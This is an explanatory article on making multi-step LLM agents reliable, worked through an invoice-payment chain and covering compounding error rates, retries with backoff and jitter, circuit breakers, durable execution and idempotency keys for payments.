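# Reliability engineering for chained AI agents: retries, fallbacks and stress-testing before production

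## What a chained agent is and how its errors accumulate

A chained agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, with later steps using the results of earlier ones. A language model only turns text into more text, so it needs a surrounding program, called the harness, to supply its input, carry out the requests it writes and track progress. Businesses run chained agents in customer service, programming and back-office work, where a mistake in one step can lead to a wrong refund or a payment to the wrong account. Reliability engineering is the work of keeping the whole sequence correct when part of it fails. Its vocabulary and much of its method come from older research on computer systems that have to keep running.

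Most chains in use are short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68 per cent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Even in chains this short, a small error rate at each step can add up to a large error rate for the whole chain.

### The invoice chain

Consider a company that handles its suppliers' invoices with a chain of six steps:

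1. Read the email that carries the invoice.
2. Extract the fields: supplier name, invoice number, amount, due date, bank account.
3. Look up the supplier in the company's database.
4. Check the amount against the contract with that supplier.
5. Enter the payment in the accounting system.
6. Notify the accountant.

The model does step 2 by itself, since extraction only requires reading and writing. The other steps need outside software, which the model uses through structured requests named tool calls. In step 5, for example, the model writes the name of a payment function with a supplier number, an amount and a date. The harness passes this request to the accounting system and adds the reply to the context, which is the text the model reads before it produces its next output. By step 5 the context holds the email, the extracted fields, the supplier record and the result of the contract check,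 along with any mistakes in them.

A run is one execution of the chain, from email to notification. Only steps 5 and 6 have side effects, which are lasting changes outside the chain. Repeating a database lookup does no harm, but repeating a payment sends the money twice. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark for agents in business workflows, passes an agent only if it produces exactly the required side effects and no incorrect extra ones. By that standard, an invoice run succeeds when the accounting system holds one payment, for the right amount and to the right account, and the accountant has one accurate message, regardless of the model's closing summary.

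### Multiplying the steps

Suppose each of the six steps comes out right 95 per cent of the time. The chance that steps 1 and 2 are both right is the chance that step 1 is right, times the chance that step 2 is right given that step 1 was. The same reasoning extends to all six steps, and so far it is only the definition of conditional probability. The simplification comes next. If the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the odds of another, each conditional chance equals the step's ordinary success rate, and the chance that every step is right is the product of the six rates:

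P(all six right) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If each of the six steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so roughly one invoice in four goes wrong somewhere. For the whole chain to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.83 per cent of the time.

Real steps have different success rates, and multiplying them shows which steps are most worth improving. Suppose the rates are 0.99, 0.95, 0.98, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.999, where 0.90 is the rate for the contract check. The chain's overall success rate is then about 0.80. Raising the contract check to 0.99 lifts it to 0.88, while perfecting the notification step would barely change it.

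A chain's reliability also depends on its length. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates that if each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 90.4 per cent of the time with ten steps, 36.6 per cent with a hundred and 0.004 per cent with a thousand. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same relation to find the number of steps H at which the chance of a flawless run falls to a chosen level s. They get H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the success rate of each step. For s = 0.5, H is 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 139 when p = 0.995. Halving the error rate doubles the length a chain can reach, so a small gain per step can matter a great deal over a long task. Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes a constant, independent success rate for each step and no correction of errors. They offer it as an illustration, and their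 own experiments violate both assumptions.

### Where the product misleads

A later step can correct an earlier error. For example, step 2 might misread an amount of €1,840 as €1,340. If the contract check in step 4 finds the agreed price of €1,840 and the model goes back to the email, the run still succeeds. If the contract check repairs four in five extraction errors, the effective success rate of step 2 rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and that of the chain from 0.74 to 0.77. A retry, meaning another attempt at the same step by the same means, has a similar effect when the step fails openly and the new attempt has a real chance of going differently.

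Correction has a much larger effect over long chains. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model in which each step has a 3 per cent chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an uncorrected error has a 5 per cent chance of turning it into an irreversible failure. Without recovery, about a tenth of runs survive a hundred steps. If each step also has a 25 per cent chance of correcting an existing error, about six tenths survive. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on finding mistakes while they can still be undone. In the invoice chain, mistakes can be undone only until step 5.

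Another counterexample is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), in which Meyerson and colleagues split a task into the smallest possible pieces and used error detection and voting on each piece. Under the product rule, a million steps that each succeed 99.99 per cent of the time would have essentially no chance of finishing without an error. The method suits work that splits into tiny pieces with checkable answers, and an invoice dispute may not split that way.

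The product rule is also used as an argument against language models in general. According to this argument, if each token (a word or fragment of a word) has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a passage of a hundred tokens is right only 37 per cent of the time, so long outputs are bound to be unreliable. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reply in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, that later text often revises earlier text, and that errors come in clusters. Their alternative formula combines other researchers' findings, and nobody has yet fitted it to a benchmark. Still, their objection to treating errors as uniform and independent seems right, and it applies to an agent's steps as well as to tokens.

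An agent that could correct an early mistake may not do so. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes what usually happens instead: a wrong identifier or a missing filter enters early, later steps reuse it as if it were sound, and the final output is consistent with itself but wrong. Wang and colleagues looked for this in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the larger of their two collections, the original mistake typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 72 per cent of all the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the end, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs without a human check of agreement, and a sample of failures cannot show how often agents repair their mistakes and succeed. Still, the finding fits the invoice case, where the contract with the right price can be in the context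 while the model enters the wrong one.

The product of the steps' success rates can also be wrong because their errors are not independent. If 5 per cent of invoices arrive as illegible scans, and all six steps fail on those and succeed on the rest, each step has a success rate of 0.95 and so does the whole chain. If each step instead fails on a different 5 per cent of invoices, 30 per cent of runs contain a failure and the chain succeeds 70 per cent of the time. These are the extremes, so without knowing how the errors of six 0.95 steps relate, we can say only that the chance of a flawless run lies between 0.70 and 0.95. The product, which assumes independent errors, is 0.74, near the bottom of that range. It is therefore too pessimistic when steps in a row tend to fail together.

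For backups, by contrast, multiplying can overstate reliability, which is dangerous. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of wrong invoices. Multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 1 per cent, but if both miss the same invoices, the rate stays at 10 per cent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured the overlap in 18,000 tasks that passed from one agent to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90.0 per cent of the tasks in which at least one failed. The model was small and failed often, so the figure may not hold for stronger systems. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association between their failures, which suggests that sharing a model accounts for at least part of it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise engineers not to multiply component reliabilities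 unless they have evidence that the components fail independently.

Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns and found that its later answers got worse, though models trained to reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

So far the question has been whether one run succeeds, but a company that processes thousands of invoices also needs to know what happens over repeated runs. Two measures with similar names describe this. The older one, pass@k, comes from code generation and is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k runs succeed.

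For a single task with a success rate of 90 per cent, independent runs and k = 5, the two come out as follows:

pass@5 = 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999

pass^5 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The same agent on the same task looks nearly perfect by one measure and mediocre by the other. Which measure matters depends on the work. A programmer who can test five candidate solutions and keep the one that passes cares about pass@5. For invoice processing, one correct run in five is not enough if the four incorrect runs also entered payments.

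In practice, engineers have to estimate the true success rate from n runs with c successes. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, which gives 0.50. A true rate of 90 per cent implies 0.59, but ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that when every run succeeds, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true rate may be well below one. An agent with a 90 per cent success rate gets through ten runs without a failure about a third of the time.

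Raising an average success rate to the power k predicts the chance of k successes in a row only if every task is equally hard. In the τ-bench results from 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 per cent of retail tasks in a single run. Raising that to the eighth power gives 2 per cent, but the measured pass^8 was about 25 per cent, because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites the same pattern in data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In that data, 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, against about 60 per cent expected if runs were independent. A company that knows only its average over all invoices therefore cannot tell whether every invoice carries a modest risk or one supplier's invoices fail every time.

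The same mixing of easy and hard tasks complicates a well-known claim about task length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of work, measured by how long the task takes a human. If so, the task length an agent can manage 80 per cent of the time is about a third of the length it can manage half the time. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the success curves cannot establish whether it does, because a collection of tasks with constant but different failure rates produces the same curve.

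### Faults and failures

To fix a chain, engineers need to know what goes wrong as well as how often. They describe this with terms from dependable computing, and the standard reference is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is a departure from what the chain needed, whether or not anyone notices, and a fault is its underlying cause. *Dependability and its Threats*, a companion taxonomy by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, also counts it as a failure when a system does exactly what its specification asks but the specification described the job badly. For example, if the invoice chain's specification doesn't mention credit notes, the chain may pay one as though it were a bill.

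What counts as a fault depends on where one stands. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, apply the terms at the point where an agent calls a tool, and there a failure of the tool's server is a fault from the agent's side. They also separate content failures, in which a result arrives but is wrong or unusable, from timing failures, in which it arrives late or never. The invoice chain offers an example of each term:

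| Term | Example in the invoice chain |
|---|---|
| Fault | An update to the accounting system swaps the meaning of two date fields |
| Failure | The chain schedules a payment for the wrong day |
| Signalled failure | The supplier lookup returns an error code |
| Silent failure | The lookup returns an empty list with status "ok", although the supplier is on file |
| Transient fault | The supplier database restarts and is back within a minute |
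| Permanent fault | The password for the contract archive has expired, and every request fails until someone renews it |
| Wrong content | Step 2 reports €1,340 for an invoice of €1,840 |
| Wrong timing | The accounting system confirms the payment after the harness has stopped waiting |

Whether a fault is permanent does not determine whether the resulting failure is signalled. An expired password is a permanent fault that usually produces a signalled failure, but a badly written tool could return an empty result instead, making the failure silent. Iannillo and colleagues add an intermittent class for faults that come and go in bursts.

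Iannillo and colleagues examined 57,240 discussion threads from public projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting tools to models. Among the 13,824 failures they could classify fully, 91.3 per cent were permanent and under 1 per cent transient. Explicit errors made up 71.2 per cent, wrong content without an error message 19.1 per cent, and delays and missing replies 9.7 per cent. As the researchers say, people report problems that persist and that they can reproduce, so the counts overstate permanent faults. The counts probably also understate silent faults, because someone has to notice a fault to report it.

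Whether a mistake produces an error message often depends on the tool's design. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the software returns an error when the agent uses a payment method that is not on the customer's profile. But it accepts a wrong number of paid bags, because it leaves the baggage rules to the agent. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), Kraishan found that agents detected a fault that came without an error message 32 percentage points less often than faults that came with one.

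The harness can also hide a failure that would otherwise be obvious. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 runs of one multi-agent system and found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Sometimes no single component is at fault. Pan and colleagues describe a failure in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. An old contract in the invoice archive could lead to a wrong payment in the same way, even with every component working as intended.

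### Four views and what they dispute

Engineers take different approaches to making a chain reliable. Those who come from distributed systems see a chain as a set of programs communicating over an unreliable network, so they use time limits, retries and saved progress. Others think explicit errors are the easy part and focus on making empty, partial and stale results visible. A third group relies on second sources, such as another model, a substitute tool or a human reviewer. Security engineers would treat every piece of text the chain reads as untrusted, because anyone can send the company an email.

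A single chain can use all of these, and people mostly disagree about how much each one helps. They disagree about whether a retry gives a model a fresh chance or just repeats the same mistake, and whether stronger models will make most of this engineering unnecessary. They also disagree about how well a successful demonstration or a passed pre-release test predicts how a chain will perform in daily use.

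## The case for borrowing from distributed systems: timeouts, retries and saved progress

A distributed system is a group of programs on separate machines that work together over a network. Any one of them can crash, slow down or lose contact while the rest keep running, and engineers have spent decades learning to cope with this. Many engineers see a chained agent as a distributed system. In the invoice chain, the harness runs on one machine, the model on its provider's servers, and the supplier database and accounting system on other machines.

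On this view, many of the problems agents face are old ones that better models won't remove. *LogAct*, a paper from Meta (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), states that "even an omniscient and omnipotent agent is subject to failures and asynchrony" (replies arriving at unpredictable times). If the machine running the harness restarts halfway through processing an invoice, it loses anything held only in memory. A network fault can make a working machine appear to have failed, and that machine may reconnect after another has taken over its work.

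The remedies are also practical because they sit in ordinary code around the model. Engineers can test them as they test other code and keep them when they switch models. Standard software libraries already include many of them.

### Time limits

A timeout is the longest a program waits for a reply. Without one, a single lost reply can hang an invoice run indefinitely. The hard part is choosing how long to wait. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, a collection of articles by Amazon's engineers, starts from the share of healthy calls one is willing to abandon by mistake. If that share is 0.1 per cent, the timeout should equal the time within which 99.9 per cent of calls finish. A shorter limit is risky because a slight slowdown can make every call time out, and all the callers then resend their requests to a service that is already slow.

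A time limit that is far too long also does damage. Google's chapter *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a service with 1,000 threads, each handling one request at a time. The service receives 1,000 requests a second and normally answers each in a tenth of a second, so about 100 threads are busy. If 5 per cent of requests never finish and the time limit is 100 seconds, the stuck requests alone would need 5,000 threads. The service runs out of threads, and about 80 per cent of all requests fail.

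Amazon's method suits model calls less well than database lookups. *Build resilient generative AI agents*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), points out that it is hard to predict how many times an agent will call its model or how long each call's text will be. A timeout that suits the supplier lookup would cut off a model in the middle of a long contract, so each tool and model needs its own timeout.

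The whole run also needs a deadline, and each step should be told how much time is left. Google calls this deadline propagation. If the first server in a series allows 30 seconds and uses 7 before it calls the second, the second gets 23. If the second uses 4, the third gets 19. Without this rule, a server can keep working on a request after its caller has timed out. The rule also lets the harness in the invoice chain stop before the payment step if only two seconds of a ten-minute run remain, rather than send a payment and time out before the confirmation arrives.

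### Retry, repair or stop

When a call fails, the harness has to decide whether a retry could succeed. AWS's *Retry behavior*, which documents the libraries that programs use to call Amazon's services, sorts errors into three classes. The libraries retry transient errors, such as a broken connection, after a short wait. They wait longer before retrying throttling errors, which a service returns when a caller has sent too many requests. They return non-retryable errors, such as a denied permission, directly to the calling program. The class depends on the specific error code, because broad categories are unreliable. An HTTP 400 status usually means that something is wrong with the request, but the libraries retry a 400 that carries the code for a request timeout.

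When an ordinary program sends an invalid request, the request will keep failing until a programmer fixes the code. With an agent, the harness can add the error message to the context, and the model can write a corrected request. *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures*, one of AWS's coded recommendations for agents, includes repairs of this kind, such as revising the prompt when the model's output fails validation or rebuilding the context when the agent cannot read its stored memory. These repairs differ from traditional retries, which send the same request again. They also need their own limit, because a model can produce a long series of different wrong requests.

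| What the harness receives | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The connection to the supplier database breaks | Retry after a short wait |
| The model provider reports too many requests | Retry after a longer wait |
| The accounting system rejects the date format | Show the model the error and let it rewrite the call |
| The contract archive reports an expired password | Stop and alert a person |
| The payment call times out | Find out whether the payment went through before doing anything else |

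An error that looks permanent can be temporary. Some services copy new data between machines with a delay, so a record can be missing at one moment and present the next, according to the Amazon Builders' Library article. A supplier whom a colleague has just added may come back as "not found" and then appear a second later, so one delayed retry is a reasonable response to that error.

### Backoff and jitter

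Retrying failed requests immediately can make an outage worse, a problem engineers call a retry storm. Google describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which are sent again a second later along with 10,100 new ones. The server now receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, then rejects 300 the second after. The load keeps climbing even though users' demand hasn't changed. Eventually the server may crash, and its work would shift to other servers.

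The standard precaution is exponential backoff, in which the wait doubles after every failed attempt up to some maximum. Backoff alone has a flaw. If a thousand programs fail at the same moment, they all compute the same waits and come back together. Adding randomness, known as jitter, spreads them out. Brooker (2015), in *Jitter*, introduced the idea to many programmers through a companion article on the AWS architecture blog, and traces it to earlier work by Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson on network messages that drift into step with one another. The version in AWS's libraries, called full jitter, computes each delay as:

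delay = random(0, 1) × min(cap, base × 2ⁿ)

Here n is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on, and random(0, 1) is a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. AWS sets the base at 50 milliseconds for transient errors and 1,000 milliseconds for throttling errors, with a cap of 20 seconds. After a throttling error, the first wait is between 0 and 1 second and the next is between 0 and 2 seconds, so two retries add 1.5 seconds on average. These values belong to a newer set of rules that customers still have to switch on.

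A Google Cloud outage in June 2025 suggests how much jitter can shorten recovery. According to the hosting company Vercel, parts of a control service restarted without randomised backoff and overloaded the database they relied on. Recovery took about 2 hours 40 minutes in the region most affected by the overload, compared with roughly 40 minutes elsewhere.

Backoff only postpones work, which helps if the service will have room for it later. Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, argues that in a long overload it helps only where it reduces the total amount of work, which depends on how requests arise. Suppose ten workers take invoices from a queue, one at a time. A worker that waits also delays its next invoice, so the overload eases. If the company instead starts a new agent for every incoming email, new agents keep making their first calls while others wait, and backoff barely reduces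 a long overload. Brooker concludes that backoff needs a separate limit on the number of retries.

### Caps, and how nested retries multiply

The simplest limit on retries is a maximum number of attempts, which AWS's libraries set at three for most services. But a chain has several layers, and each may have its own limit. Suppose the accounting system's database goes down. The database library makes three attempts before it reports an error, the tool that wraps the accounting system repeats that process up to three times, and the harness makes three attempts at the whole tool call. One payment request then leads to as many as 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the database. Google's example has four attempts at each of three layers, for 64 calls, and Amazon's has three attempts at each of five layers, for 243.

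Agents add a layer of retries that older systems lack, because the model may request the same call again after reading the final error. If it requests the call three times in all, 27 calls become 81, even though every library stays within its retry limit.

The usual remedy is to retry in only one layer. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends this for operations that use few resources, but notes that a retry from the top repeats work the lower layers had already finished. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) suggests zero or one retry for services low in the stack. For a chained agent, the harness is probably the best place to retry. Unlike a database library, it has access to the run's deadline and to information about which calls have side effects, and it counts retries more reliably than a model.

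A cap per request still allows many retries when thousands of requests fail together, so large services also limit the total. Google gives the example of limiting each running program to 60 retries a minute, after which it stops retrying failed requests. AWS's libraries tie the limit to recent success. Each program starts with 500 tokens and uses 14 for a retry after a transient error or 5 after throttling. A successful retry returns the tokens it used, and a request that succeeds at the first attempt adds one. In normal operation the token balance stays full and has no effect. In a long outage the tokens run out, and the libraries return errors immediately.

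Spending needs a cap as well, because an agent can waste money without causing an error, for instance by searching the same archive over and over. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* proposes limits for each reasoning cycle, each task and each day, with a separate cap on tool calls. Software outside the agent's loop checks these limits before each call, so text in the prompt cannot make the agent bypass them. The tool-call cap matters because every result stays in the context, and the company pays for that text again with every later model call. If a failed search returns 5,000 tokens early in a run and ten more model calls follow, it adds 50,000 tokens to the bill, though caching can lower the price.

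### Circuit breakers

If a tool has failed for every run in the last minute, the next run has little to gain from calling it. A circuit breaker is a piece of code that stands between the callers and the tool and stops such calls. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with making the pattern popular. The breaker has three states:

- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures.
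- **Open:** the count has passed a threshold, so every call gets an error at once and none reaches the tool.
- **Half-open:** after a set interval, the breaker lets a trial call through. If it succeeds the breaker closes, and if it fails the breaker opens again.

AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* gives example settings for a circuit breaker, which stops an agent from calling a failing tool. In the example, the breaker opens when half the calls in a 60-second window fail or when five in a row time out, and it allows a trial call after 30 seconds. The document describes circuit breakers as the most effective single control against failures that spread from one part of a system to another.

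Other Amazon engineers are less keen on circuit breakers. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, objects that modern services are built to fail in part, and that a breaker turns a partial failure into a complete one. Suppose the supplier database keeps suppliers from A to H on one machine and the rest on others, and the first machine is overloaded. If the breaker opens, invoices from a supplier called Weber stop even though its machine is working. If the breaker stays closed, it does nothing for the overloaded machine. Amazon Builders' Library adds that breakers make a system switch between two modes, which is hard to test and can slow recovery. Its preferred method is the token approach, which always lets first attempts through and limits only retries.

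Brooker's *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022) uses a simulation to compare token buckets with circuit breakers that block only retries. Both gave high success at low failure rates without the heavy extra load of unconditional retries. Both got worse when Brooker divided the same traffic among more clients, because each client then made too few calls to judge the failure rate, so the breakers opened too early and the token buckets emptied too slowly. A company that starts a new process for every invoice has the same problem. AWS advises keeping the counts for agents in a shared store across runs, which solves the problem but adds another component that can fail.

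The disagreement comes partly from different aims. Amazon's engineers worry mainly about overloading the service, while a company running agents also pays for the model's time during each call that is bound to fail. A reasonable compromise is to limit retries everywhere with retry tokens and keep full circuit breakers for tools that tend to fail as a whole, such as a single accounting system.

### Abnormal's move to saved progress

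Some runs fail even with careful retries. A common arrangement puts a failed job in a retry queue and, after a set number of attempts, moves it to a dead-letter queue for a person to investigate. This keeps one unreadable invoice from blocking the rest, but that invoice stays unprocessed until someone checks the queue.

Abnormal, an email security company, used a message system called Kafka to deliver jobs to its first agents, including one that investigates emails and judges whether they are threats. Each Kafka message represented one complete agent run. Kafka tracked whether a run had finished but not how far it had got, so a failure near the end sent the whole run back to the beginning. Abnormal considers this a fair trade-off for short runs. But as models improved, the agent consulted more internal services and took longer, so each restart repeated a larger number of expensive model calls.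 Every team also had to write its own recovery code.

Restarting a run from the beginning after each failure wastes more work as runs get longer. Suppose each step has a 5 per cent chance of a transient failure that the harness detects. Finishing a six-step run takes an average of 7.2 step executions if every failure restarts the run, and 6.3 if only the failed step is repeated. For a fifty-step run, the averages are about 240 and 53. If the harness allows only three attempts at the whole fifty-step run, 21 per cent of runs finish, compared with more than 99 per cent if it allows three attempts at each step.

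Abnormal moved its agents to Temporal, a system for durable execution, which means that a program's progress survives if the machine running it crashes. Temporal divides the program into a workflow and activities. The workflow is the code that decides what happens next, and it must make the same decisions given the same history. Activities are operations that interact with outside systems, such as model requests and tool calls, and Temporal records the result of each. After a crash, another machine reruns the workflow code from the start. When the code reaches a completed activity, Temporal supplies the recorded result instead of repeating the call. Actual execution resumes at the first activity with no recorded result.

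If the invoice chain ran this way and crashed after the contract check, it would reload the results of steps 1 to 4 from the record almost immediately and continue at the payment. Each activity can also have its own policy. Abnormal, for example, separates services the agent can do without from those whose evidence it needs, where a failure may mean withholding the verdict.

AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP01 Design workflows in stages with incremental recovery* similarly advises agent builders to divide a run into stages, save a checkpoint after each and resume from the last one. Each stage should end where the finished work is useful by itself, such as a fully extracted invoice, and its output should pass a check before the next stage begins. The check matters because checkpoints save mistakes too. If step 2 has saved €1,340 for an invoice of €1,840, every resumed run starts with the wrong amount.

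### Why recorded outputs must be replayed

If a system saves only the inputs and has the model redo its part after a crash, the model can write different text from the same input. Suppose step 2 extracted €1,840 from an invoice, the contract check approved it, and the machine crashed. If the model then extracts the amount again and gets €1,340, the run continues with €1,340 in its context and a saved approval for €1,840.

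The same problem defeats protections in outside systems. In the experiments in *ACRFence* (2026), agents restored from a checkpoint made different tool calls than before, and these got past duplicate checks, which assume that a restarted program repeats its requests exactly. Durable execution therefore treats a model call as an activity with a recorded result. Similarly, when *AgentRewind* (2026) returns an agent to an earlier point, it restores the preceding model outputs and tool results from a log instead of producing them again.

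Sometimes the engineer wants a different output. *AgentRewind* also lets an agent go back after a mistake, with a note about what it has learned, and continue differently. *ACRFence* calls such a deliberate new path a fork and distinguishes it from a replay. A harness has to track whether it is forking or replaying, because a fork that starts after the payment step can pay again.

Even people who favour the borrowed methods disagree about how far they apply to agents. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that durable execution depends on a developer laying out the steps in advance, with an action that undoes each one, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Abnormal's design largely solves the problem of laying out steps in advance, because its workflow is a general loop that records the model's choices like any other results. The problem of undoing steps remains, because a harness can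 restore its own record of a run but cannot restore the accounting system or recall a message the accountant has read.

*LogAct* writes every intended action to a durable log before carrying it out. After a crash, the model reads the log, checks the outside systems to see how far the interrupted action got, then completes or reverses it. In a test, an agent running a long file-checksum job recovered this way without repeating finished work. Balakrishnan and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee a clean recovery, since it depends on the model's judgement.

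### How much a retry is worth

All this machinery starts working only when something has registered a failure. The effect of that condition is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that a step succeeds and d the share of its failures that the harness detects. A step with one retry can succeed in two ways. The first attempt succeeds, with probability p. Or it fails, with probability 1 − p, the harness notices, with probability d, and the second attempt succeeds, with probability p. The total is:

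P(step succeeds) = p + (1 − p) · d · p

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.5, this is 0.974 for each step and about 0.85 for a chain of six. The same calculation for other detection rates gives the following, where the last column lets the harness retry as often as it detects a failure:

| Share of failures detected | Chain succeeds, one retry per step | Chain succeeds, unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5% | 73.5% |
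| 0.5 | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.8 | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.9 | 95.7% | 96.9% |
| 1 | 98.5% | 100% |

The top and bottom rows are the best argument for this school. One retry per step, which costs little, can cut a chain's failures from one invoice in four to about one in seventy. The rows between them show that the benefit is limited by how many failures the harness detects. When it misses half of them, unlimited retries add less than half a percentage point to what one retry achieves. For the whole chain to succeed 99 per cent of the time, the harness would have to detect about 97 per cent of failures, however many retries it allowed.

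The formula is also optimistic in assuming that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. This is false for a permanent fault and doubtful when the same model rereads the same text. The formula also assumes that the harness never rejects a correct result. If a check that catches half the failures also rejects 5 per cent of good results, the chain's success rate with one retry falls from 85 to 84 per cent, and the company pays for more calls.

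If a harness reacts only to error codes and timeouts, d is the share of failures that produce one of them. That share may be high for the supplier lookup, where most failures come from a database or a network. It is close to zero for the extraction step, because a model that misreads an amount returns it in the same form as a correct one, so retries, breakers and checkpoints would all let the €1,340 through.

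## Retrying an action that may already have happened

The harness can safely repeat a supplier lookup that times out, but not a payment. Suppose step 5 of the invoice chain requests a payment of €1,840 and no reply arrives in time. The request may have got lost on the way. The accounting system may have made the payment, and the confirmation may have got lost on the way back. Or the request may still be waiting in a queue, and the payment will go out in a minute. The harness receives the same timeout in every case, and whatever it does next can turn out badly:

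| What actually happened | If the chain retries | If it assumes success | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request got lost | One payment | No payment | No payment |
| The payment went out, but the confirmation got lost | Two payments | One payment | One payment, missing from the chain's records |
| The request is still waiting | Two payments | One payment, slightly later | One payment, after the chain has given up |

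AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* points out that performing an action at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives, is fairly easy. Performing it exactly once is harder and usually needs the receiver's help.

### How an idempotency key works

The usual form of help is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver carries it out at most once. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, list 19 organisations and software projects that use such keys, including the payment companies Stripe, Adyen and PayPal. For the invoice payment, the procedure would be:

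1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key for this payment and saves it.
2. The harness sends the payment request together with the key.
3. The accounting system looks up the key. If the key is new, the system makes the payment and stores the key with the result. It may also store a fingerprint of the request, meaning a short code computed from its contents.
4. If no reply arrives, the harness sends the same request with the same key.
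5. The accounting system recognises the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

Under the draft, if a retry arrives while the original request is still running, the receiver should return a conflict error and the sender should wait. The receiver should also reject a request that reuses a key with different contents, which would catch a retry in which the model had changed €1,840 to €1,340.

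The key has to stay the same for every attempt at a payment. *Idempotency and retries*, part of AWS's documentation for its software that saves a program's progress, recommends creating the key in a separate step whose result is saved. Otherwise, a program that restarts after a crash creates a new random key, and the receiver treats the retry as a new payment.

Receivers don't keep keys forever. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe can delete a key in version 1 of its interface once the key is 24 hours old. If the sender reuses a deleted key, Stripe carries out the request as new. Chargebee, a billing company, recognises repeats for only 30 minutes. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a study of payment software, points out that a key protects a payment only if the longest possible delay between two attempts fits within the receiver's retention period.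 Quick retries with backoff easily fit, but a failed invoice may wait in a dead-letter queue from Friday to Monday, and by then Stripe may have deleted its key.

### When the model rewords the request

A model that writes a request again may change it. Restored agents got past duplicate checks this way in all ten of *ACRFence*'s trials. If the harness computes the key from the text, even a change in wording produces a different key. For example, if the first attempt describes a payment as "Invoice 4471" and the retry describes it as "Payment for invoice no. 4471", the accounting system pays twice, even though the supplier, amount and account are the same.

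Ignoring the request's wording solves only part of the problem. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, in which an agent's code had failed after making some of its changes. In 30 cases the agent's recovery made harmful changes, 132 in total. They calculated how many of these a key computed from the request would have matched to an earlier request. A key based on nearly all of the request's contents would have matched 100, and one based only on target identifiers, quantities and amounts would have matched 118, including 13 copies of one address that the agent had saved under new names.

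Both kinds of key would also have matched about 250 changes that the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it. Similarly, if a company computed keys from the supplier and the amount, two genuine invoices for €1,840 from one supplier would get the same key, and the accounting system would pay only one.

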